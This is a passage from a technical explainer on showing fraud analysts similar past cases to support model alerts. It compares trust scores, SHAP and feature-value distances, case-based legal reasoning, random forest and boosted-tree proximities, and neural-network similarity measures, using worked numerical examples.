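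Jiang and colleagues tested the trust score on five public data sets with three types of model: a neural network, a random forest and logistic regression. They ranked the test cases by trust score and checked how often the model was right about the cases at the top and wrong about those at the bottom. The trust score consistently separated right from wrong predictions better than the model's own confidence did. Its advantage shrank as the model became more accurate, and on large image data sets it offered little or no improvement.

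Later tests were less favourable. *Detecting Misclassification Errors in Neural Networks with a Gaussian Process Model* (2020) compared ways of spotting a network's errors on many data sets arranged in rows and columns, as payment records are. The trust score often did worse than the network's own confidence. On a set of 130,064 cases it scored 0.19 against 0.36, although on a set of 106 cases it scored 0.79 against 0.54. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) compared several methods, including the trust score, on six data sets and found that none consistently beat the model's own confidence. An institution should therefore test the trust score on its own alerts before relying on it.

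*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) describes a method that combines the model's output with the new case's similarity to its nearest neighbours in every class to learn how far to trust the prediction.

Weerts and colleagues object to the trust score for other reasons, which would apply even if it worked perfectly. An analyst who sees only a number cannot inspect the cases behind it. If the fraud at 0.2 came from a gang that the police have since arrested, an analyst who saw only a trust score of 2 would not know to discount that case. The score also ignores most of the neighbourhood, so it would still be 2 if the next fifty neighbours were all legitimate.

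On the other hand, a number is quick to read, and an institution can use it to decide which alerts to review first. Every analyst also reads the same value from it, whereas two people may draw different conclusions from the same plot. The objection is a good reason not to show the number alone, but a tool can show it with the cases.

Van der Waa, Schoonderwoerd and colleagues take this middle course in *Interpretable confidence measures for decision support systems* (2020). Their measure subtracts the weight of the neighbours that contradict the prediction from the weight of those that support it, then divides by the total, giving a score from −1 to 1. With the inverse-distance weights above, the camera would score (6 − 5.5)/11.5, or about 0.04, so the evidence is almost evenly split. The tool can explain the score by showing how many similar cases it found and in how many the prediction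 would have been correct, and it can display those cases.

Van der Waa and colleagues interviewed operators who use an autopilot to keep ships in position at sea. The operators understood this measure better than two standard alternatives, but they initially preferred a neural network's own confidence output because they expected a good measure to be complicated. In a separate survey about self-driving cars, 40 people preferred a general summary of the car's past experience to one that added a specific case in which its advice had been wrong. The researchers suggest that confirmation bias may be the reason. For a fraud analyst, the cases the model got wrong are often the most useful, so users' preferences are a poor guide to what the display should leave out.

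### The dashboard

Weerts and colleagues placed the neighbour plot on a dashboard next to the model's score and a chart of the alert's SHAP values. Their published example uses data about customers leaving a company rather than fraud, but the layout is the same for both. Four fraud analysts at the bank later tried the approach.

The SHAP chart can prevent a mistake that analysts may make when they see a similar past case. Nugent and Cunningham describe McSherry's argument that people may assume every feature the two cases share supports the prediction. Suppose the camera's nearest neighbour was a fraudulent purchase that was also delivered to the card's billing address. An analyst might conclude that delivery to the billing address is suspicious, but the SHAP chart shows that this feature lowered the camera's score by 25 points.

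A slider lets the analyst change k, the number of neighbours on the plot. For the camera, the plain share of frauds is 100% with one neighbour, 33% with three and 40% with five. The weighted share is steadier, at 100%, 53% and 52%. Very large values of k don't help either, because Van der Waa and colleagues found that as k grows, the neighbours come to include nearly all the stored data and the estimate drifts towards the overall mix of outcomes. For the merchant's reviewed orders, that would be 15% fraud. Analysts can use the slider to check whether a conclusion still holds when k changes. But an analyst with a hunch can also keep moving it until the plot supports the hunch, so it would be sensible for an institution to set a default value and record any changes.

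One of two additions Weerts and colleagues proposed is a time filter, which would let the analyst limit the plot to cases from a chosen period. If all the fraudulent neighbours are two years old and all the recent ones are legitimate, the fraudsters may have abandoned that method, and the older cases are then of little use in judging today's alert.

The other addition is counterfactual cases, which show how a transaction would have to differ for the model to make another prediction. A related tool, ExplainExplore, already offers something close to this. It shows similar predictions next to the effects of small changes to the input, according to *RATE-Analytics* (Collaris, Pechenizkiy and van Wijk, 2024), an account of a research project with Rabobank and the insurer Achmea. Data scientists in Achmea's debt-management department used the tool to find problems in a model and to support everyday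 decisions.

An analyst could use such a tool to see whether the model would still have flagged the camera order if the account had been a month old. That altered order never took place, so it has a score but no outcome to check the score against. It helps explain the model, but a real past order from a month-old account would also provide evidence about whether the model was right.

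## When should two similar-looking transactions be judged dissimilar?

Weerts and colleagues argue that choosing past cases by feature-value similarity, or closeness in recorded data such as the amount and the age of the account, can show analysts misleading cases. For example, a model might apply different rules to payments above and below $10,000. Payments of $9,990 and $10,010 that match in every other way would look almost identical in the data, but the model would score them by different rules. If the past payment was a false alarm, that may be only weak evidence that the new alert is false too.

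Weerts and colleagues therefore propose comparing SHAP values. Two transactions count as close if the same features raised or lowered their scores by similar amounts, even if the underlying data differ. This form of model-based similarity helps the analyst see how often the model has been right when it flagged a payment for these reasons. But the analyst also needs to judge whether the model's decision line makes sense, and the near-identical payment on the other side of that line helps with this. A tool that ranks cases by SHAP values alone will tend to hide that payment.

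### Four distances and one alert

Weerts and colleagues compared four distances. Let xᵢ and zᵢ be the values of feature i for two transactions x and z, and φᵢ(x) and φᵢ(z) the matching SHAP values. In straight-line (Euclidean) form, the distances are:

| Distance based on | Formula |
|---|---|
| Feature values | √ Σ (xᵢ − zᵢ)² |
| Feature values weighted by global importance | √ Σ gᵢ (xᵢ − zᵢ)² |
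| Feature values weighted by local importance | √ Σ lᵢ (xᵢ − zᵢ)² |
| SHAP values | √ Σ (φᵢ(x) − φᵢ(z))² |

The global weight gᵢ reflects how much a feature matters to the model overall and is the same for every alert. A standard choice is the feature's average absolute SHAP value over many cases, which *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) uses. The local weight lᵢ reflects how much the feature matters for a particular alert, so the tool has to calculate it for each one. The feature's absolute SHAP value for that alert can serve as the weight.

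In an invented example, alert A is for a payment of $10,100 to someone the customer has never paid. The case base holds two other payments to new payees, B for $9,900 and C for $25,000. The average score is 0.20.

| Payment | Amount | SHAP value of the amount | SHAP value of the new payee | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (alert) | $10,100 | +0.40 | +0.10 | 0.70 |
| B | $9,900 | −0.05 | +0.30 | 0.45 |
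| C | $25,000 | +0.38 | +0.12 | 0.70 |

The payee is new in all three cases, but this raises B's score far more than the others. In this model, a new payee matters mainly when the payment is small, and SHAP values divide such joint effects between the features involved. A was flagged mostly for its size, whereas B's score is above average only because the payee is new.

With amounts in thousands of dollars, a global weight of 0.20 for the amount and a local weight of 0.40, the four distances from A are:

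| Distance based on | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|
| Feature values | 0.20 | 14.90 |
| Feature values weighted by global importance | 0.09 | 6.66 |
| Feature values weighted by local importance | 0.13 | 9.42 |
| SHAP values | 0.49 | 0.03 |

B is the nearest case by three of the distances and C by the fourth. Weighting the amount cannot change the order here, because it stretches the whole scale evenly. A payment $200 below A is as far from A as one $200 above it at any weight, although only one of them is across the threshold.

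SHAP values are also easier to compare than feature values, because they are all in the units of the score. A distance based on feature values has to add dollars to days, so someone has to decide how many dollars should count as much as one day. It also needs a rule for features such as merchant type, which have no natural numerical scale.

Most fraud models respond less sharply to a small change in amount than the example suggests. A random forest averages over many trees, and they seldom all split at the same amount. If only a few of several hundred trees split between $9,900 and $10,100, the SHAP values of A and B would be almost the same and the two payments would remain neighbours. SHAP distance separates near-identical transactions only as much as the difference between them affects the model's output.

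### What weighting is good for

In 2005, Nugent and Cunningham introduced the idea of weighting features by their local importance. Like LIME, their method fits a simple model, here a linear one, to the black-box model's predictions for altered copies of the new case. Copies that resemble the original count for more. The size of each coefficient shows how sensitive the prediction is to that feature near the new case. The method uses these sizes as weights when it searches the training data for the nearest case.

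Nugent and Cunningham demonstrated this on a neural network that predicted people's blood alcohol from their weight, sex, meals, units drunk and time spent drinking. For someone who had drunk nothing, the method found that only the number of units mattered, so a past case with a different body weight was still a perfect match. A global weighting would have counted the difference, because body weight matters for nearly everyone else.

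The method also explains the remaining differences between cases. In one example, the network predicted a blood alcohol level of 26 for a man who had drunk 9.9 units over 200 minutes. The retrieved case was a man with a level of 21 who had drunk 9.6 units over 270 minutes. According to the accompanying text, the longer time and the smaller amount both lowered the second man's level. A fraud analyst could use a similar note next to each neighbour. Nugent and Cunningham judged their examples convincing but did not test them on users.

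SHAP values measure something different from Nugent and Cunningham's coefficients, and the choice between them matters for local weighting. In the earlier camera order, delivery to the card's billing address lowered the score by 25 points. Suppose 90% of orders go to the billing address and the feature acts independently of the others. The feature's SHAP values then average zero across all orders, so delivery elsewhere must raise the score by 225 points. A tool that used the 25 as a weight would treat the delivery address as almost irrelevant and retrieve orders sent elsewhere as close matches. Nugent and Cunningham's method would test other addresses and show that the feature matters a great deal.

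### Neighbours that repeat the score

SHAP neighbours have a less obvious weakness, which follows from the fact that the values add up. *Shapley Value-Guided Adaptive Ensemble Learning for Explainable Financial Fraud Detection* (2026) gives the rule in its standard form, where φ₀ is the average score:

score(x) = φ₀ + φ₁(x) + … + φₙ(x).

When one score is subtracted from another, φ₀ cancels, and the gap is the sum of n differences between SHAP values. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a sum of n numbers is at most √n times the square root of the sum of their squares. That square root is the SHAP distance, so

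score gap ≤ √n × SHAP distance.

A and C are 0.03 apart, so their scores can differ by at most 0.04, and in fact they are equal. The online merchant's model had 111 features, and √111 is about 10.5, so the scores of two orders at a SHAP distance of 5 points could differ by at most 53 points on the 0 to 1000 scale. The real gap would usually be much smaller, because it reaches the limit only if every feature's SHAP value differs by the same amount in the same direction.

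The closest SHAP neighbours of an alert therefore always have scores similar to its own. If 15% of them were fraudulent, the analyst may have learned little more than that about 15% of transactions with this score are fraudulent. This helps when scores are badly calibrated, because the analyst can use the neighbours' fraud rate as a rough correction. But an analyst who treats a high score and a cluster of fraudulent neighbours as two independent warnings is partly counting the same evidence twice.

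The inequality does not work in reverse, so two transactions with the same score can be far apart in SHAP values. A payment with SHAP values of 0.10 for the amount and 0.40 for the payee would have the same score as A but lie at a distance of 0.42, because the model reached the score for other reasons. SHAP neighbours can therefore provide information that the score does not. An institution could measure how much by comparing their fraud rate with that of all past transactions with the same score. If 40% of an alert's SHAP neighbours were frauds, against 15% of all transactions with that score, the difference would come from the reasons behind the score, provided there were enough neighbours to rule out chance.

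### When the near-identical case matters more

Suppose the case base contains 200 past payments to new payees just below $10,000 and 200 just above, and 30 in each group were fraudulent. The fraud rate is 15% in both groups, so the outcomes don't justify a jump in the score from 0.45 to 0.70, and the analyst has a good reason to discount alert A. But an analyst who sees only the nearest SHAP neighbours sees only payments above $10,000, and can't tell from them that the threshold is arbitrary.

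If there were 12 frauds below the line and 60 above it, the fraud rates would be 6% and 30%, and the analyst would be right to treat B as dissimilar. Such a difference is plausible for cash, because US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, and people with something to hide have a reason to stay below that limit. Unlike SHAP values, which describe only the model, outcomes on the two sides can show whether a difference that affects the model's output also corresponds to a difference in actual fraud rates.

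Tree-based models can split on irrelevant features. In *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, Loecher (2020) trained a random forest to predict which *Titanic* passengers survived and included each passenger's ID number among the features. The ID number has no bearing on survival, but it received sizeable SHAP values. A tool that compared passengers by SHAP distance would have separated some of them partly by ID number.

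It seems best to retrieve some cases by each kind of distance and to mark any case that closely matches the transaction's data but received a very different score. The analyst can then check whether the difference has a sensible explanation.

Conversely, very different transactions can have the same SHAP values. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that cases with similar explanations can have different feature values. A and C are an example, since a model with a single split at $10,000 treats $10,100 and $25,000 alike, even if criminals use the two amounts differently. Similarly, a model might add 0.15 to the score when the customer is under 21 and also when the customer is over 80. Their SHAP values would match, even though the young customer may be lending an account to a criminal and the old one may be the victim of a scam.

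More fundamentally, SHAP values may not capture a model's reasoning. Caraker and colleagues cite a 2024 proof by Bilodeau and others that, for sufficiently flexible models, attributions of this type may predict the model's behavior no better than guessing. The same small change, such as a slightly later payment date, might therefore affect the model's output quite differently for two transactions with matching SHAP values.

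### Distinguishing a precedent

All four distances measure how large the differences are and ignore which outcome they favour. Lawyers, by contrast, distinguish a precedent (argue that it does not apply to the case at hand) by pointing to differences that favour the other outcome. A difference that only strengthens the case for the original outcome is no reason to set the precedent aside.

Prakken and Ratsma (2022), in *A top-level model of case-based argumentation for explanation*, apply this idea to predictions by machine-learning models. They start from a rule developed by the philosopher John Horty, under which a new case must get the same outcome as a precedent if it is at least as favourable to that outcome on every feature. Van Woerkom, Grossi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fortiori Case-Based Reasoning*, illustrate the rule with the risk of reoffending. If a court has classed a 30-year-old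 with five prior offences as high-risk, it must also class a 24-year-old with ten as high-risk, assuming that youth and prior offences both increase the risk.

Applied to the three payments, and assuming that larger payments are more suspicious, the rule gives:

| Past payment | If it was fraudulent | If it was legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| B ($9,900) | Supports fraud, since A is larger | Can be distinguished, since A is larger |
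| C ($25,000) | Can be distinguished, since A is smaller | Supports legitimacy, since A is smaller |

B is the stronger precedent for A if both past payments were fraudulent, and C is the stronger one if both were legitimate. No distance could produce this result, because a distance doesn't depend on how the past cases turned out.

A new case is often stronger than the precedent on some features and weaker on others. Prakken and Ratsma model the argument over such cases as a dialogue, in which one side points out a difference that weakens the comparison and the other replies that something else makes up for it. In their example from trade-secrets law, the defendant in the precedent deceived the owner, while the defendant in the new case bribed an employee. One act can substitute for the other because both are questionable ways to obtain a secret. Similarly, a past fraud may have involved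 a new delivery address, while today's order goes to the usual address but follows a change of phone number. An analyst might accept the substitution because either change could mean that someone has taken over the account.

This method would have difficulty with fraud data. Prakken and Ratsma tested it on 8,124 descriptions of mushrooms, 500 applications to master's programmes and 7,032 customers of a telephone company, some of whom had left. They called a case inconsistent if the method required it to have the same outcome as another case, but it had the opposite one. Nearly 99% of the mushrooms were consistent, but only 48% of the telephone customers were. Fraud is probably closer to the telephone data, because honest and fraudulent purchases can look the same. Under this method, one legitimate payment of $50,000 from a day-old account to a new payee would be a precedent for clearing every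 less suspicious payment at the bank.

Precedents are easy to find in a large case base, so finding one does little to show that a prediction is correct. Among the telephone customers, Prakken and Ratsma found a precedent with no relevant differences for 96.9% of a classifier's correct predictions, but also for 93.5% of its incorrect ones. For the master's applications, the figures were 95.1% and 68.8%, so a missing precedent was a useful warning there. In the three full data sets, each case also had an average of between 77 and 106 equally good precedents, which was too many to choose from.

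Inconsistency may be a warning sign. On the telephone data, the best classifier had an F1 score of 0.89 for consistent cases and 0.72 for inconsistent ones, and Prakken and Ratsma suggest telling users which kind they are looking at. An inconsistent case is one that ended differently from what some precedent required, so a classifier could be expected to find it harder to predict. But Prakken and Ratsma determined consistency from each case's known outcome, which an analyst with a fresh alert doesn't have. The analyst can see only whether past cases support both outcomes, and the experiment does not show how informative that is.

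Researchers have since tried to make the method more tolerant of such data. *Model- and data-agnostic justifications with A Fortiori Case-Based Argumentation* (Peters, Bex and Prakken, 2023) rates each precedent by how consistently the rest of the case base supports it. This replaces the claim that similar cases always end the same way with the claim that they usually do. *An Argumentative Explanation Framework for Generalized Reason Model with Inconsistent Precedents* (Fungwacharakorn, Bourgne and Satoh, 2025) extends a related form of explanation to precedents that conflict. Van Woerkom and colleagues found that, in US reoffending data, a fairly small number of "landmark" cases forced the outcomes of almost all the others. If fraud data had the same structure, analysts could concentrate on a short list of cases, but a wrongly recorded outcome in one landmark case would mislead them about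 many alerts.

The assumption that each feature always counts toward the same outcome is harder to fix. Van Woerkom and colleagues repeat Prakken and Sartor's example that rain and heat are each a reason not to go jogging but together may be a reason to go. In fraud, the payment amount doesn't always count the same way either. A large payment is usually more suspicious than a small one, but thieves also test stolen cards with tiny purchases. Prakken and Ratsma's model cannot represent a feature that is suspicious at both extremes, and they doubt that it suits models in which features interact strongly.

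The legal rule also hasn't clearly improved on ordinary similarity. A Dutch master's thesis, *Combining A Fortiori Reasoning and a Similarity Measure in Case-Based Reasoning*, tested the two together on decisions about whether people with health conditions were fit to drive. The combination matched human decisions less well than a similarity measure alone, and the legal rule alone left many cases undecided.

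The most useful thing fraud analysts can take from this research is therefore probably a question to ask about each neighbour: given how the past case ended, does this difference make the same outcome more or less likely for the alert? SHAP values can help answer it. For the amount, they are 0.40 in A and 0.38 in C, so the extra $14,900 makes almost no difference in this model. An analyst who thinks it should matter has a reason to doubt the comparison.

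### Facts that are missing from the data

Some of the differences that matter most are not in the data. Suppose two customers order the same camera on the same day from accounts of the same age, and the model gives both orders a score of 560. The first customer has confirmed the purchase by phone, but nobody has reached the second. The two orders have identical features and SHAP values, so all four distances between them are zero, but an analyst should still treat them differently.

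Peters and colleagues note that recorded features may be only some of what influenced a past decision, which is one reason apparently identical cases can have opposite outcomes. An analyst whose alert has ten close neighbours, nine legitimate and one fraudulent, may want to know how the fraudulent one differed. If investigators wrote down how they resolved each case, the tool could show their notes next to the outcomes.

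A system designed for the Dutch police points the analyst to missing facts that could change its advice. *Towards Transparent Human-in-the-Loop* (Odekerken and Bex, 2020) describes how it would compare suspicious web shops with earlier ones. In one example, a shop seems honest because its company registration and tax number are valid, as they were for an earlier honest shop. The system also shows that its advice would change if payments went to a foreign bank account, which the analyst can find out only by making a payment. Analysts can also correct the recorded facts or add new ones. If no precedent applies, the system returns "undecided" and the analyst's decision becomes a new precedent.

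The same approach would suit the camera orders. When a tool shows neighbours that customers later confirmed as genuine, it could include a note that the comparison depends on a confirmation today's order does not yet have. The analyst would then know that phoning the customer would help more than seeing another ten neighbours.

### A test with simulated users

Weerts and colleagues tested the four distances with simulated users before showing the tool to people. For each case, a program retrieved 1 to 500 neighbours and estimated the probability of a positive outcome from the share of positives among them, either unweighted or weighted by distance. The four data sets were Adult (census data on incomes), Phoneme (speech sounds), Churn (customers who leave a company) and Fraud Detection.

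The researchers used average precision to compare these estimates with the model's own score. Average precision measures how well a ranking puts the positive cases at the top. To calculate it, one finds the share of cases down to each positive case that are positive, then averages these shares. Suppose two of five alerts are frauds. If the neighbour-based estimates place them first and third, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/3) / 2, or 0.83. If the model's score places them second and fourth, it is (1/2 + 2/4) / 2, or 0.50.

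SHAP distance gave the best results on every data set except Churn. On Adult, though, the neighbours did worse on average than the model's own score. On Phoneme and Fraud Detection, the simulated user needed about 20 neighbours before the estimates became useful, which is evidence against displays that show only one or two.

This is encouraging but limited support for comparing explanations. If the four distances were equally good, any given one would still come first on at least three of the four data sets by chance about one time in twenty. SHAP neighbours may also have done well because their scores are similar to that of the case in question. Choosing them therefore uses much of what the model has learned, whereas choosing neighbours by unweighted feature values uses none of it. The experiment did not include a distance based on the score alone, so it cannot show whether SHAP neighbours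 did well because their explanations were similar to the case's or only because their scores were.

The simulated users also had an easier task than a person would. They weighted every neighbour exactly as the formula prescribed, even when there were 500, and never tired or fixated on one striking case. A person reads the distances off a flattened plot, may forget the base rate, and has already seen the model's score.

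In other ways the simulation may understate what people can do. An analyst can discount some of the neighbours and combine the rest with the score, which the simulated users did not have. Even on Adult, where the neighbours rank cases worse than the score does, they might still correct some of its mistakes. Comparing the average precision of the two rankings would not show this, because it does not test what someone could achieve with both.

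### Does training data in the case base flatter the result?

The case base in this experiment contained both the model's training data and its test data, which could have affected the results in two ways.

One limitation of the experiment is that the model had learned only from the training data, while the simulated user could also look up the outcomes of other test cases. Some of the neighbours' advantage over the score may come from this extra data. A live tool has the same advantage, since the case base keeps growing after the model has been trained. But an institution could get some of the same benefit by retraining the model, so the experiment may overstate the neighbours' advantage over an up-to-date score.

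A model partly memorises the cases it was trained on, which distorts their SHAP values. Loecher showed this with simulated data in which only 5 of 50 features affected the outcome. Each tree in a random forest trains on a random sample of the cases, so Loecher could calculate SHAP values separately for the cases a tree had trained on and those it had not. SHAP values ranked a relevant feature above an irrelevant one 73% of the time for unseen cases but only 56% of the time for training cases, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

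Memorisation can make a neighbour plot look more clear-cut than it should. Suppose 100 past payments have almost the same data and 30 of them were fraudulent. A forest that has memorised some of the outcomes might score the 30 frauds at about 0.7 and the other 70 payments at about 0.1. A new payment of the same kind has no memorised outcome, so it would score about 0.3. That score is closer to those of the legitimate payments, so the new payment's ten nearest SHAP neighbours could easily all be legitimate, even though three in ten such payments are fraudulent.

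Another model-based measure, which counts how often two cases end up in the same branch of a random forest's trees, can have a similar distortion. *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* (2022) reports that the measure exaggerates the separation between classes if it doesn't account for which cases each tree was trained on. *Supervised Manifold Learning via Random Forest Geometry-Preserving Proximities* (2023) describes the exaggeration as slight.

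Memorisation can improve or worsen the SHAP distance's results in the experiment. In the example above, it makes the estimate worse. The extra outcomes give all four distances an advantage over the model's score. The published comparison cannot separate these effects. A better test would retrieve only cases that the model had not trained on and compare the estimates with those of a model that had learned from the same outcomes.

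## How can similarity be measured inside the model?

SHAP distance compares summaries of how a model scored two transactions. A tool can also compare how the model processed the transactions internally. In a tree-based model like the online merchant's, it can check whether they followed the same branches. In a neural network, it can compare the numbers the network calculates before it produces a score, or the changes that training on each transaction would make to the network.

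### Transactions that share a leaf

A decision tree applies a series of tests to a transaction, such as whether the price is above $500, until the transaction reaches an end point called a leaf. The tree's prediction is usually the share of training cases in that leaf that were fraudulent. Two transactions in the same leaf had the same result on every test applied to them, so the tree does not distinguish between them.

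Leo Breiman, who developed random forests, used this to define a similarity known as random forest proximity:

proximity(x, z) = number of trees in which x and z share a leaf / number of trees.

An alert and a past order that share a leaf in 300 of 500 trees have a proximity of 0.6. *Case-based Explainability for Random Forest* (2024) subtracts proximity from 1 to get a distance, which here is 0.4. As with SHAP distance, this doesn't require putting dollars and days on a common scale, and features that the trees never split on have no effect.

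A forest that classifies well can still produce poor neighbours. Olson and Wyner (2018), in *Making Sense of Random Forest Probabilities*, simulated 1,000 cases with 50 features, only one of which affected the outcome. The probability of a positive outcome was 30% when that feature was below zero and 70% when it was above. One forest tried one randomly chosen feature at each split, and another tried 30. Both achieved the lowest possible error rate. But the first forest's leaves mixed cases from both sides of zero, so its probabilities bunched around 50%. The second forest's probabilities centred on the true values. An institution that wants to use proximity should therefore check the neighbours as well as the forest's accuracy.

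### Neighbours that add up to the score

Plain proximity gives a leaf shared with one past case the same weight as a leaf shared with a thousand. It also ignores which cases each tree trained on, which exaggerates the separation between classes. *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities* introduces a measure, RF-GAP, that corrects both problems. For a new alert, it works like this:

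RF-GAP measures the similarity between an alert and a training case z by giving z a weight. In each tree of the random forest, z scores 1/n if it is among the n training cases in the alert's leaf, and 0 otherwise. The weight of z is the average of these scores over all trees.

Each tree trains on a random sample of the cases, and a case drawn twice counts twice. When the tool looks up a training case instead of a new alert, it uses only the trees that did not train on that case.

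Suppose a forest has four trees. The alert's leaf contains past order D in the first tree, D and E in the second, E and F in the third, and E, F, G and H in the fourth. D and H were fraudulent.

| Past order | Outcome | Proximity | RF-GAP weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Fraud | 0.50 | 0.3750 |
| E | Legitimate | 0.75 | 0.3125 |
| F | Legitimate | 0.50 | 0.1875 |
| G | Legitimate | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
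| H | Fraud | 0.25 | 0.0625 |

The fraud shares in the four leaves are 100%, 50%, 0% and 25%, so the forest's score is their average, 0.4375. The RF-GAP weights add up to 1, and the two frauds account for exactly 0.4375 of that total. With plain proximity as the weight, the fraud share would be 0.75/2.25, or 0.33. The nearest case under proximity is E, which was legitimate, but under RF-GAP it is D, because D was the only training case in one of the alert's leaves.

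The match between weights and score holds for any forest that averages the values in its leaves. If each tree casts a single vote for fraud or legitimate, the proof applies only when every leaf contains cases of one class. On 18 of 19 public data sets, predictions from RF-GAP neighbours had the same error rate on new cases as the forest. Predictions from plain proximity matched the forest's error rate on four of the data sets and differed from it by up to 11.5 percentage points on the others.

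RF-GAP neighbours explain the score faithfully because the score is the weighted average of their outcomes. If an investigator found that D was actually legitimate, correcting its outcome without changing the trees would lower the score by D's weight, from 0.44 to 0.06. An analyst can therefore see how much an alert depends on one past case. SHAP neighbours may not explain the score faithfully, because a past case can have similar SHAP values without having contributed to the score.

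Because the match is exact, the weighted fraud share of RF-GAP neighbours completely repeats the score, whereas SHAP neighbours repeat it only partly. An analyst who has seen a score of 0.44 learns nothing from a weighted fraud share of 44%. The analyst can learn from the cases themselves, which might have wrongly recorded outcomes or differ from the alert in ways the model ignored. Cases that the institution has resolved since training the forest can also add new evidence. Plain proximity works well for these because neither they nor the alert influenced any of the trees.

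A short list of neighbours also accounts for only part of the score. *Enhanced Local Explainability and Trust Scores with Random Forest Proximities* (2023) applied RF-GAP to a forest trained on 7,500 financial trades. For a random sample of 50 new trades, it took about 500 neighbours on average to come close to the forest's prediction. A display of ten neighbours should therefore show their combined weight, so that an analyst knows how much of the score they account for.

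The same paper uses the weights to estimate when a prediction is likely to be wrong. It averages the model's errors on the neighbours, with closer neighbours counting for more. For one badly predicted trade, this average was 36.67, compared with 18.27 for the whole training set. A fraud tool could warn analysts when the model has often been wrong about the cases nearest to an alert. It should calculate each neighbour's error using only trees that were not trained on that neighbour, because a forest partly memorises its training data.

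### Boosted trees

Gradient boosting, another common way to build tree-based models, adds trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects the errors of those before it. The trees are not equally important, so a proximity for boosted models counts each shared leaf according to the tree's weight w:

boosted proximity = sum of w over trees with a shared leaf / sum of w over all trees.

If three trees have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, two transactions that share a leaf only in the first have a proximity of 0.6, compared with 0.33 if all trees counted equally.

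This version does not reproduce the model's score. *AXIL* (2023) comes closer, writing a boosted model's prediction as a weighted sum of the training outcomes, much as RF-GAP does for forests. *Revisiting Forest Proximities via Sparse Leaf-Incidence Kernels* (Aumon, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) points out that AXIL was developed for predicting quantities and that its weights can be negative. In a fraud version, a past fraud with a negative weight would lower the alert's score. That may describe the model's arithmetic correctly, but it would be hard to explain to an analyst who expects similar cases to have similar outcomes.

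Brophy and Lowd (2020), in *TREX*, take a different route called representer points. They train a second, simpler model to imitate the boosted one. Its prediction for a transaction x is a sum over the training cases:

f(x) = Σ αᵢ yᵢ k(x, xᵢ).

Here k is a similarity based on the leaves the two transactions reach and the values in those leaves, αᵢ is the importance of past case i, and yᵢ is +1 or −1. A past case with an importance of 0.2, a similarity of 3 and a y of +1 adds 0.6 to the prediction. The sign of yᵢ comes from the boosted model's prediction for the past case, so a false alarm that the model still classifies as fraud counts towards fraud. The tool would have to show the case's real outcome separately.

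Brophy and Lowd tested whether this could expose bad data. They took census records in which nobody under 18 earned more than $50,000, kept 98 of those young people in the training set, and relabelled 83 of them as high earners. The model then wrongly predicted high incomes for some 17-year-olds. A cluster of very similar training cases contributed heavily to one of these predictions, and that cluster contained 97 of the 98 young people. A fraud team could use the method to trace a strange alert back to wrongly recorded outcomes. However, although the method explains the second model's prediction exactly, it explains the boosted model's score only approximately, and its accuracy depends on how closely the second model imitates the boosted one.

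### The cost of comparing leaves

Comparing every pair of cases in every tree is impractical for large data sets, because a million cases form about 500 billion pairs. Aumon and colleagues avoid most of this work by storing the leaf that each case reaches in each tree. The program then compares only cases that share at least one leaf, and the results are still exact. Once the forest was trained, they calculated all the RF-GAP weights among one million cases from a physics data set in under a minute, using less than 16 GB of memory and no graphics processor. In their tests, the computing resources needed grew almost in proportion to the number of cases.

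A tool handling one alert needs even less, because it just sends the alert down each tree and looks up the past cases in the leaves it reaches. With 500 trees and 20 cases per leaf, it looks up at most 10,000 entries.

The savings shrink when trees are shallow, as they often are in boosted models. A tree six splits deep has at most 64 leaves, so a million cases would average at least 15,625 per leaf. Across 500 trees, one alert could then involve nearly eight million entries. A computer can handle that for a single alert, but comparing all million cases with one another would take far more computation.

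TREX takes longer because it has to train its second model. On a census data set of 299,285 people, Brophy and Lowd needed about 1,900 seconds to set it up and then 4.7 seconds to calculate every training case's contribution to one prediction. LeafInfluence, an earlier method that estimates how each training case affected the model, took 29,900 seconds (about eight hours) for a single prediction. Once it is set up, TREX is fast enough for an analyst who spends a minute on an order, but LeafInfluence is not.

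### Similarity in a neural network

A neural network has no leaves. It turns a transaction's features into a list of numbers, turns that list into another, and so on through several layers until it produces a score. The lists in between are called hidden layers. If hᵢ(x) is the i-th number in a hidden layer for transaction x, the distance is

hidden-layer distance = √ Σ (hᵢ(x) − hᵢ(z))².

Suppose the last hidden layer outputs 0.9 and 0.1 for an alert, 0.8 and 0.2 for one past payment, and 0.1 and 0.9 for another. The distance from the alert is 0.14 for the first payment and 1.13 for the second, whatever their amounts and dates.

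The other measure comes from the way networks learn. During training, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the network is about a case. The gradient of the loss, g, lists how the loss would change with each of the network's adjustable parameters, and training uses it to correct them. Two cases are similar if their gradients point in the same direction:

gradient cosine = g(x)·g(z) / (|g(x)| |g(z)|).

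The result is 1 if both cases would push the parameters in the same direction, 0 if their effects are unrelated, and −1 if they would push in opposite directions. An alert has no known outcome yet, so the calculation uses the model's predicted class.

### Three tests of similarity measures

*Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues, 2020) compared these and other measures on two image, two text and two tabular data sets. It set three minimum requirements for a measure that selects past cases to explain a prediction.

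The model randomisation test checks whether a similarity measure depends on the model. The test ranks the training cases by similarity to a new case twice, first using a trained model and then using one with random parameters. A good measure should give two unrelated rankings. Distance between raw inputs always fails because it gives the same ranking both times.

In the identical class test, the nearest training case must belong to the class the model predicted. Hanawa and colleagues argue that users would find it nonsensical if a tool justified the prediction "cat" with a picture of a dog.

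For the identical subclass test, they merged each data set's classes at random into two groups and trained a model to tell the groups apart. The nearest case had to come from the same original class as the new case. For example, if cats and frogs were in the same group, a cat had to be matched with a cat. The test used only correct predictions.

| Measure | Randomisation test | Identical class | Identical subclass |
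|---|---|---|---|
| Raw-input distance | Failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Last hidden layer, distance | Passed | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| All hidden layers, distance | Failed | 0.848 | 0.691 |
| Influence function | Passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Gradient cosine | Passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

The scores are the average share of new cases that passed. Gradient cosine did best overall, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. Influence functions estimate how much the loss on a new case would grow if a particular training case were left out of training. They did badly because they kept selecting the same few training cases with unusually large gradients. Gradient cosine avoids this by dividing by the gradients' lengths.

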